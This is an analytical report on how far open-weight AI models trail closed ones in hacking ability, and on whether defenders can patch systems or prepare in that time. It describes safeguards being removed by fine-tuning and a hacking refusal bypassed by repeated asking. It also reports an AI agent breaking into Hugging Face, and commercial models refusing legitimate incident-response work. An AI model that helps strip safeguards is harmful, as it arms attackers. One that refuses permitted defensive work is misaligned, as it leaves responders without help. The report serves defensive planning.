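# The open-weight lag compared with the time defences take

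## The lag between closed and open models, and why it is treated as time to prepare

An AI model's weights are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through an app or a programming interface that the developer can monitor, restrict or shut down. Dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed models and some months later in open-weight ones. The best evidence concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that closed models led throughout.

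In December 2026 AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy in every run they completed. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted route for an attacker. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. The open-weight lag is the time from the first closed model with a given ability to the first open-weight model that matches it. For this ability, the lag starts with GPT-6 Astra.

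Several researchers, and now AISI, describe the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They attach so much weight to a delay of months partly because of what a developer gives up on the day of release.

### What ends when the weights are out

Open-weight models are often called open-source, which overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that open source traditionally includes the data and the code, and that many "open" AI releases withhold both. For misuse, the weights matter most, because they hold the result of the expensive training and let others change the model. They also make these models useful. As AISI notes, an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it without worrying that a supplier will alter or discontinue it.

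*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the model's weights. Users were downloading that model more than three million times a month, and nobody has a reliable way to stop existing copies from running or spreading.

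Governments can also cut off access to closed models. According to Lawfare, in 2026 the US administration banned worldwide access to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unusually strong hacking abilities, and lifted the restrictions at the end of June. No single company can carry out such an order once a model's weights are on thousands of private machines.

The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are, monitor for signs of misuse and close accounts. A developer can do none of this when people run its open-weight model on their own hardware. Licence terms still formally apply, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

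Some of the safeguards that ship with an open-weight model are filters, separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers, and a user who holds the weights can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trains into the model. These are shallow, and fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples, can remove them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities in place. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards tuned away. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally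 refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by asking again a few times.

A partial exception is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues present this filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard. Casper and colleagues agree that it has markedly reduced what some models know about biological risks, but they also cite an attempt on gpt-oss that did not work. It is unclear whether filtering can help with hacking, because attack and defence rely on much of the same knowledge.

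Developers' control over closed models is also imperfect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, using ten examples and at a cost of less than 20 cents. Limits on open weights would not have prevented this. But OpenAI could inspect the examples that customers send, or end the service, while a company that has published its weights has no comparable remedy. Closed weights can also leak. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama leaked online one week after the company had offered it to researchers on request. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses even this imperfect control, so it has to act on any doubts beforehand. The Chinese company Z.ai did so in August 2026, when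 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Why permanent restriction fails

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and a former member of OpenAI's board, disputes the view that release should be prevented because it is irreversible. She begins with an argument she has often heard from people who work on AI safety. They reason that AI is improving at programming and scientific research, and that at some point this could make it much easier to cripple critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. Enough people would like to do such things that some will try. Society cannot at present reliably stop them, and a single success might kill thousands or millions. They conclude that the only way to manage the danger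 is to keep such models out of general circulation.

Toner thinks every step in this chain is basically right except the last. Her main example of that step is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose to track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that terrorists could misuse, and build technical safeguards into AI systems. She objects to the goal of keeping these measures effective indefinitely, not to the measures themselves.

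Her reason is cost. The best model of the day gets more expensive to train over time, while the price of matching any particular earlier model falls, and falls fast. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had worked through the same dynamic in a small formal model. Write *i* for the money a developer spends on computation for training, and *p* for the performance of the model that comes out. Then

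*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)),

where *h* converts money into computing operations and *a* converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *h* and better training methods raise *a*. It follows that any fixed level of performance comes within reach of a smaller budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also follows that any fixed budget buys more performance than before (the performance effect), so the largest spenders can stay ahead and keep finding new abilities first. The falls in cost have been steep. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

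Toner concludes that policy can aim at two different targets. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the time. Someone tracking how quickly the field is approaching human-level AI needs to watch only these systems, which are few and easy to spot because training one may take hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability in any system. Her examples are the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Restrictions on chip exports might plausibly limit who can build a giant cluster, but they can't stop anyone from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement. According to Toner, it often takes only a couple of years for a task that once needed a world-class cluster to run on a laptop with a good gaming chip.

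She illustrates the difference with an imaginary history in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Bernardi and colleagues had made much the same distinction a year earlier. They argued that rules tied to an absolute level of ability would apply to ever smaller actors, perhaps one day to individual citizens, but that rules tied to relative performance may remain workable.

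Recent prices fit the argument, although they are for running models and Toner's point is about training them. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for the closed model Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later. In the Zero Energy tests, the median cost of a successful attack was $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

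Falling training costs explain why restriction cannot last for decades, but they do not by themselves explain why an open-weight equivalent appears within months, when hardly any small group could afford to train one. That happens mostly because well-funded companies train strong models and then publish the weights, a route that Pilz and colleagues treat separately from the access effect. The decisions of a few companies therefore probably determine much of the lag, and those decisions can change much faster than chip prices fall.

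### The adaptation buffer

Unlike some opponents of restriction, Toner does not stop at arguing that nonproliferation fails, because the danger she acknowledged at the outset remains. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it. Pilz and colleagues had earlier called this the "critical period". Toner would welcome modest efforts to lengthen the gap.

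Her list of ways to use the time is long, and much of it doesn't involve AI. She offers it only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Operators of critical infrastructure could learn what is coming and get help reworking their security. Software firms could build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive products before attackers have them. For biosecurity, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease surveillance.

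Bernardi and colleagues distinguish attempts to change which abilities exist and who has them from adaptation, which takes the spread of an ability as given and reduces the resulting harm. Adaptation can reduce harm at several points. For example, to defend against a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails, a company might make staff contact details harder to find, train its staff to recognise the emails, and leave false documents on its servers so that a successful thief gets less of value.

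Toner has heard people argue that each generation of frontier AI can protect against attackers who use the previous one. She expects this to work to some extent in some cases, and counts it as one way to use the buffer. Pilz and colleagues are wary about biology in particular, where even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

Toner also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to powerful tools that people can misuse, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if such machines escaped human control.

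### When a delay is worth having

Toner does not claim that the buffer will be long enough. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive together amid economic and geopolitical turmoil, and in that case she does not like society's chances. Even a single threat could defeat the strategy. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer. Or the adaptations might prove too hard, for instance if operators of critical infrastructure could not overhaul their security in time. She still thinks effort is better spent making the most of the buffer than restricting access.

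AISI has since adopted similar language. It calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the most capable closed systems, and it described the window as short when it measured a lag of four to seven months in July 2026. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) apply Toner's idea to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early access to Mythos. They think the head start is valuable but could easily be wasted. They compare this to China's response to Covid-19. Lockdowns kept the virus out for two years, but the vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. They think hospitals, utilities and port authorities risk wasting their head start in the same way, because access to a powerful model does little for an organisation without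 the staff to use it.

Not everyone agrees that the lag is the thing to worry about. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that people who say an open-weight equivalent of Mythos will arrive before digital infrastructure is ready conflate too many unknowns, and that restricting open models on that basis could weaken cybersecurity. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may draw money and political attention away from repairing infrastructure. Toner would agree with much of this criticism, which is aimed more at restriction than at preparation and does not settle whether the infrastructure will be ready.

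The lag between closed and open models helps defenders only if they can finish a defence, or most of it, before the lag ends. How much a partly finished defence helps depends on the kind of defence. If half of all hospitals have repaired a software flaw, those hospitals are safer even if the others never repair it. A vaccine halfway through its trials, however, protects almost nobody outside them. A single answer is therefore unlikely to fit all defences, so the lag has to be compared with each kind separately.

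Four kinds of defence matter most here. The first is finding flaws in software and writing fixes, which is largely work for software makers and security researchers. The second is installing those fixes, which falls to everyone who runs the software, including organisations with no security staff. The third is medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and protective devices for use against a disease or a biological attack. These have to pass through laboratories, trials, regulators and factories before they reach a patient. The fourth is rules and technical standards, which legislators, officials or committees of engineers have to agree on and people then have to follow.

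## How long the lag is

To measure the open-weight lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and calculate the time between their release dates. Estimates for models released in 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months. They differ mostly because researchers made different choices about what to test, though the choice of dates also matters.

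### A worked example

Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60. Two earlier OpenAI models had scored slightly lower: GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 150.00, and GPT-5.1, released on 13 November, with 149.71. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored higher, with 153.45, and Kimi K2.6 came 153 days, or five months, after it.

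That figure is uncertain. Epoch puts a range of 148.44 to 159.28 around Kimi K2.6's score. If the true score were two points lower, the matching closed model would be GPT-5 and the lag would be 256 days, more than eight months. If it were two points higher, the match would be GPT-5.2, from 11 December 2025, and the lag would be a little over four months. Closed models improve in steps, so a small error in a score can change which model is the match. Averages over several models are less affected.

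The scores also change between editions of the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.16 in October 2025 and 147.27 in May 2026, although the model was the same. Gaps in months are therefore easier to compare over time than gaps in points.

Release dates can also be ambiguous, because developers sometimes announce a model before publishing its weights. For misuse, the date the weights are published matters more. Moonshot launched a later model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Axios reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two weeks before the weights were due.

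A more serious limitation is that nobody can calculate a lag until a matching open-weight model is out, so the method leaves out any ability that no open-weight model has matched. In April 2026, anyone estimating when an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos would be free to download could only assume that past delays would repeat.

### Recent estimates

The shortest estimates of the lag are for general ability. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. A later Epoch analysis found a lag of four months and 8 points for the period since January 2026. Tech Jack Solutions' summary of that analysis gives a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points, so the extra month may not reflect a real increase.

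The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, found a longer lag for one model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using item response theory, a statistical method also used in school examinations. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task in half its attempts (odds of 1 to 1), a model with 400 more points has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it in ten attempts out of eleven.

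In hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier, performing like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. One of the two main tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, which means working code that uses the flaw to make V8 do something it should prevent. The other consists of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

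AISI based its estimate of four to seven months on different material, a set of 70 short tasks that each call for a specific skill, such as analysing a program without its source code, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Every model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

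The seven-month figure comes from a test on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack on its own, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, before stalling. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that is seven months older and was not the best available at the time. V4-Pro was at least seven months behind on this test, so AISI's range of four to seven months applies only to the strongest open-weight model.

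AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Going by the middle of each range, the lag in hacking shrank by about a third in a year. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, so the real lag may be a little shorter.

Epoch has since published a longer figure for a newer model, based on its Cyber ECI. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains how Epoch built this index, using a modified version of the ECI method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's tasks and networks, ExploitBench and several of OpenAI's internal tests. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one, from Microsoft, deals purely with defence. In October 2026 GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models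 on this index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed ones. That would place it at about the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that went to Project Glasswing in April. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came out only two months apart, but since AISI and Epoch used different tests, their results cannot show whether the lag grew.

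### Where the longer figures come from

Lags of more than a year belong to an earlier period. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. That interval overstates how far behind Meta was, because Llama 3.1 405B was well past GPT-4 when it appeared. In Epoch AI's October 2025 edition of the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B scores 128.05, compared with 122.11 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Its score is practically the same as the 128.42 of GPT-4o, which was just over two months old when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had already passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in early June 2024, slightly less than a year after that version's release.

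Both counts can be right because closed models improved slowly at the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, scores 126.79 points, less than five more than the June 2023 version of GPT-4. When the best closed models hardly improve, an open-weight model can come out long after the first closed model of similar ability and still be close to the best available. The longer count matters more to someone preparing defences against misuse, because it begins when an ability first appears. On that count, OpenAI kept control of GPT-4's abilities for about a year. The same could happen again if a closed model gets far enough ahead of the rest.

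### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to trust. The questions in many benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model on them. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who compared results on public and private tests. Chinese models trailed American ones by about four to six months on the public tests and by about eight to ten months on the private ones. A US government study of May 2026 found a gap similar to the one on the private tests. Tveit Ihle suspects that Chinese laboratories train their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without realising it.

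CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4 per cent, slightly ahead of Opus 4.8. Some of this contrast arises simply because every model in the comparison scores above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which leaves little room for differences. But the choice of test can still change the estimated lag considerably. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, which would mean a lag of at most two months, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which means a lag of more than four months.

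The measured lag also varies with the length of the task. AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and almost seven on its simulated network. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model fails because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a plan over many steps. Most real attacks on companies are long, so the seven-month figure may still be more useful to defenders.

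Even on one test, the length of the lag can depend on how often a model has to succeed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a simulated attack. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven. By the standard of a single success, an open-weight model had caught up, though it was still less reliable. One success in ten might be enough for an attacker, given that AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 at about $46. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and in a real company the failed attempts might give the attacker away.

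The gap was clearer on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not convert any of these results into a lag in months.

### Sudden jumps

An average lag can mislead when closed models improve suddenly. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the Cyber ECI scores of leading models since early 2025 and compared the newest models with that trend. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch later described GPT-5.6 Sol as another very large leap.

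Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models were already behind the trend. If they keep improving at the old pace, staying six or seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after it appeared. With Epoch's full interval, the wait could be anywhere from 9 to 20 months. This calculation is probably the best current argument for taking a window of more than a year seriously.

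Open-weight models can also improve suddenly. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model on Hugging Face, that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to post-training, the training that follows the expensive first stage. Its cyber ability grew faster than Z.ai had expected, and it scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on benchmarks for building exploits. These are Z.ai's own figures, but they suggest that a company can make large gains within two months without training a new model from scratch. AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After the release of GLM-5.2, Elon Musk said he expected China to match the frontier of the day by early 2027. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long.

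The size of the jump also depends on the ability. Epoch found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at building exploits, but much weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws. Companies that used it found far more flaws, but they also spent far more on the search. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, but if AISLE is right, the lag in finding flaws may be very short.

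### Unreleased models and home computers

Most estimates measure the lag from a closed model's general release. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only on that basis, and only excluding Mythos and its relatives. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing participants access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and had tested an earlier, weaker version internally before that. If companies keep their best models private for longer, open-weight models will be further behind than the published lags suggest. Defenders benefit from the extra lag only if someone tells them what the unreleased models can do.

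An open-weight model may be too large to run on the computers most people own. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year. That delay starts from the same point as the open-weight lag, so the two should not be added together. In June 2026 the security newsletter Risky Business discussed a low-skilled attacker who had given vague instructions to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let them do most of the technical work. In the newsletter's opinion, Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, could by then do the same, though nobody had tested it on that attack. If so, the delay for ordinary hacking would be roughly half a year.

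The delay before a model can run on consumer hardware probably protects defenders less than it seems to. A criminal can rent powerful machines by the hour, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers. Renting leaves a trail, though, and the cloud company could close the account. These last outside controls disappear once the criminal can run the model on a computer at home.

### Biology

The cyber figures do not carry over to biology. AISI says its results allow no conclusions about other abilities. The lag also varies between fields outside security. When Epoch tested how well models follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with an average of four months on the general index.

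CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on biology in two ways, but neither shows how long the lag is for dangerous biological abilities. The first was a set of science tests that included biology questions, and GLM-5.2 came fairly close to the leading models. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74.5 per cent against 83.0 for Mythos Preview. But good answers to exam questions are poor evidence that a model could help someone grow or alter a pathogen in a laboratory. CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this test measures only willingness to answer.

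The lag in biology could be shorter than the lag in hacking, for instance if most of the useful knowledge is in textbooks that every developer trains on, or longer if companies with closed models have better laboratory data. The windows for medical countermeasures are therefore assumptions, with much less evidence behind them than the windows for software.

### Three windows

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
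|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average on the ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average on the ECI since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 tests | Hacking, open-weight models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking: short tasks and simulated network | 4 to 7 months |
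| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking, on the Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, in Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Best models and models for consumer hardware | Up to 12 months |
| Release dates, 2023 and 2024 | GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months |

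Windows of 3, 7 and 18 months cover this range well enough to test defences against. Three months is the shortest average in the table, and about what remains of a four-month lag if defenders start a few weeks late. Seven months is the top of both AISI's latest range and Epoch's range for GLM-5.3, so it is a reasonable figure for hacking, though slightly optimistic for defenders.

Eighteen months is a deliberately generous estimate of the lag. It is longer than every lag in the table, including the 16 months from GPT-4 to Llama 3.1 405B, and allows for most of the delay that a jump like Mythos Preview's might cause. A defence that takes longer than 18 months would almost certainly come too late unless work on it began before the closed model appeared.

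## How to compare a lag with the time a defence takes

Defenders rarely get the whole lag. They need time to hear of a new ability and organise a response, and the months that pass before they start work are lost. Attackers lose time too, because downloading a model is only the first step towards using it in an attack. A simple sum combines these delays:

*W* = *L* + *u* − *s*

The usable window, *W*, runs from the day defenders start work to the day attackers can use an open-weight model with the same ability as the closed one. It equals *L* + *u* − *s*, where *L* is the open-weight lag, *u* is the time attackers need to put a model to use once its weights are out, and *s* is the time from the first demonstration of the ability in a closed model to the start of defensive work. If the lag is seven months, attackers need one month, and defenders start three months after the demonstration,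 the window is five months. If defenders start because of a forecast, before any model has the ability, *s* is negative and the window is longer than *L* + *u*.

The formula is a rough aid for the comparisons that follow and does not come from a published source. Applying it to a defence also requires the defence time, *T*, which runs from the start of work to the day the defence protects the people or systems it is meant for. The defence is ready in time if *T* is no longer than *W*. The windows of 3, 7 and 18 months are values of *W*, and they equal the lag when *u* and *s* are the same length.

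### How soon attackers can use a released model

The closest published counterpart to the formula is the mathematical model of release decisions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which treats the publication of weights and their effective use as separate events. Moonshot, for example, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres. Someone without that hardware has to rent it or wait for a smaller model. An attacker also has to choose a target, break in, keep access and avoid detection, and benchmark scores cover only the start of that work.

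On the other hand, *u* could be very short, because safeguards on open weights hardly slow anyone down, and experienced criminals already have targets and tools they can plug a new model into. A few days to a few months seems a reasonable range, though nobody has measured it.

The formula assumes that attackers wait for the open weights, but some won't. Commey lists other ways to get an equivalent model: stealing the weights, training a copy on a closed model's answers, or buying access through intermediaries. A state agency that has already got a model in one of these ways can attack at once, however long the open-weight lag is.

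Commey's model allows for this. It gives the probability that a selected group of defenders finishes deploying its protection before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly:

*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the time in years until public release, *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute. Commey gives an example in which defenders take two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), attackers take three months (*λ* = 4) and the developer waits a year (*τ* = 1). The defenders then have an 11 per cent chance of finishing first. Their chance would still be about 11 per cent if the developer never released the model.

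Commey's baseline is more favourable to defenders. In it, defenders finish in 4.8 months on average, while attackers need a little over a year to find a substitute. With these values, the formula gives defenders a 42 per cent chance of finishing in time if public release comes after 3 months, 63 per cent after 7 and 72 per cent after 18. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they show why each extra month of delay helps less than the one before when attackers have other ways to get the ability.

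### Why defenders start late

One reason is that a company can use a model in secret before announcing it. Anthropic says its staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. If *L* starts on the day of first internal use, *s* must start on the same day, and the six weeks cancel out.

Restricted access delays the start for most organisations even after an announcement. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Partners could start looking for flaws in April. Organisations outside the programme could still improve their backups or install existing fixes faster, but they couldn't use Mythos Preview to examine their own software. If an organisation has to wait for an open-weight equivalent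 to do that work, *s* is as long as *L*, and its window under the formula is only *u*.

Restrictions meant to slow attackers can also slow defenders. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, the response team had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse. Commey recounts that the commercial models the team tried first refused requests containing real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This single case does not show how often such refusals occur.

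Shortages of money and staff can also delay a defence. Suppose a hospital fixes its budget once a year, and a new ability appears one month after the budget closes. If the hospital can't pay for any work until the next budget, *s* is 11 months. With a lag of seven months and one month for *u*, its window is minus three months, so attackers are ready before the hospital starts. Ee and Kraprayoon think markets will be slow to help such organisations, because security vendors have little reason to build products for a small and fragmented group of customers. Higher pay would not quickly fix a staff shortage, since training specialists can take years.

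Another Cloud Security Alliance article uses the term "institutional lag" for the whole delay between learning about a risk and reducing it. Only part of that delay belongs in *s*. If a company takes two months to approve a project and its engineers later wait three weeks for permission to change a live system, the two months lengthen *s* and the three weeks lengthen *T*. Counting either delay twice would make the defence look slower than it is.

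In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urges companies to start immediately. He writes that OpenAI began releasing its cyber abilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage over attackers. His first piece of advice is to get the organisation's commitment, which is a way to shorten *s*. He also describes asking an OpenAI model to check his personal website, where it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. Brockman has an interest in selling such tools, and a small website whose owner can approve every change is about the easiest case. A hospital would need much longer just to decide who may approve the changes.

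The value of *s* can also be negative. Toner counts the adaptation buffer from when people can clearly forecast an ability. In her view, the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025.

### The share left exposed

Most defences roll out gradually. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of systems or people that a defence protects *t* months after work on it began. The residual exposure, the share still unprotected when the window ends, is 1 − *F*(*W*).

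In an example with invented numbers, defenders start one month after a closed model demonstrates a new ability, and attackers need one month to use the open-weight equivalent, so *s* and *u* cancel and *W* equals *L*. The defenders take one month to find a flaw and three to produce a fix. Every six weeks after that, half of the systems that still lack the fix install it.

With a lag of three months, the fix doesn't exist yet when attackers are ready. With a lag of four months, the fix has just come out and nobody has installed it, so every system is exposed. A lag of seven months leaves about twelve weeks for installation. Half the systems install the fix in the first six weeks and half of the rest in the next six, leaving a quarter exposed. With a lag of 18 months, the number of exposed systems halves more than nine times, leaving about one in 640 exposed.

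The last figure depends heavily on the assumption that everyone eventually installs the fix. But some systems have no owner who checks for updates, and others run programs that an update would break. The results below are for a case in which a fixed share of systems never gets the fix and the rest follow the same pattern as before.

| Lag | Exposed if all systems get the fix eventually | Exposed if 10% never do | Exposed if 20% never do |
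|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 months | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 18 months | 0.2% | 10% | 20% |

With a lag of seven months, slow installation of the fix still causes most of the exposure. When the lag is 18 months, almost all of the exposure comes from systems that never get the fix. A longer lag would hardly help these systems, so someone has to replace or disconnect them.

The starting date matters most when a defence is nearly ready. Assuming the lag is still seven months and every system eventually gets the fix, if defenders start two months later than in the example, the share of systems exposed when attackers are ready rises from 25 to 63 per cent. If they start two months earlier than in the example, which is a month before the closed model appears, the share falls from 25 to 10 per cent.

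### Why a median misleads

The speed at which organisations install fixes is often reported as a median, the time by which half of them have finished. A median doesn't show how long the slowest organisations take, and attackers can look for those. In the example, the median time from the start of work to installation is 5.5 months if all systems eventually get the fix, and 6.1 months if a fifth never do. Both medians fit inside a seven-month window, but at 18 months the exposed share is 0.2 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

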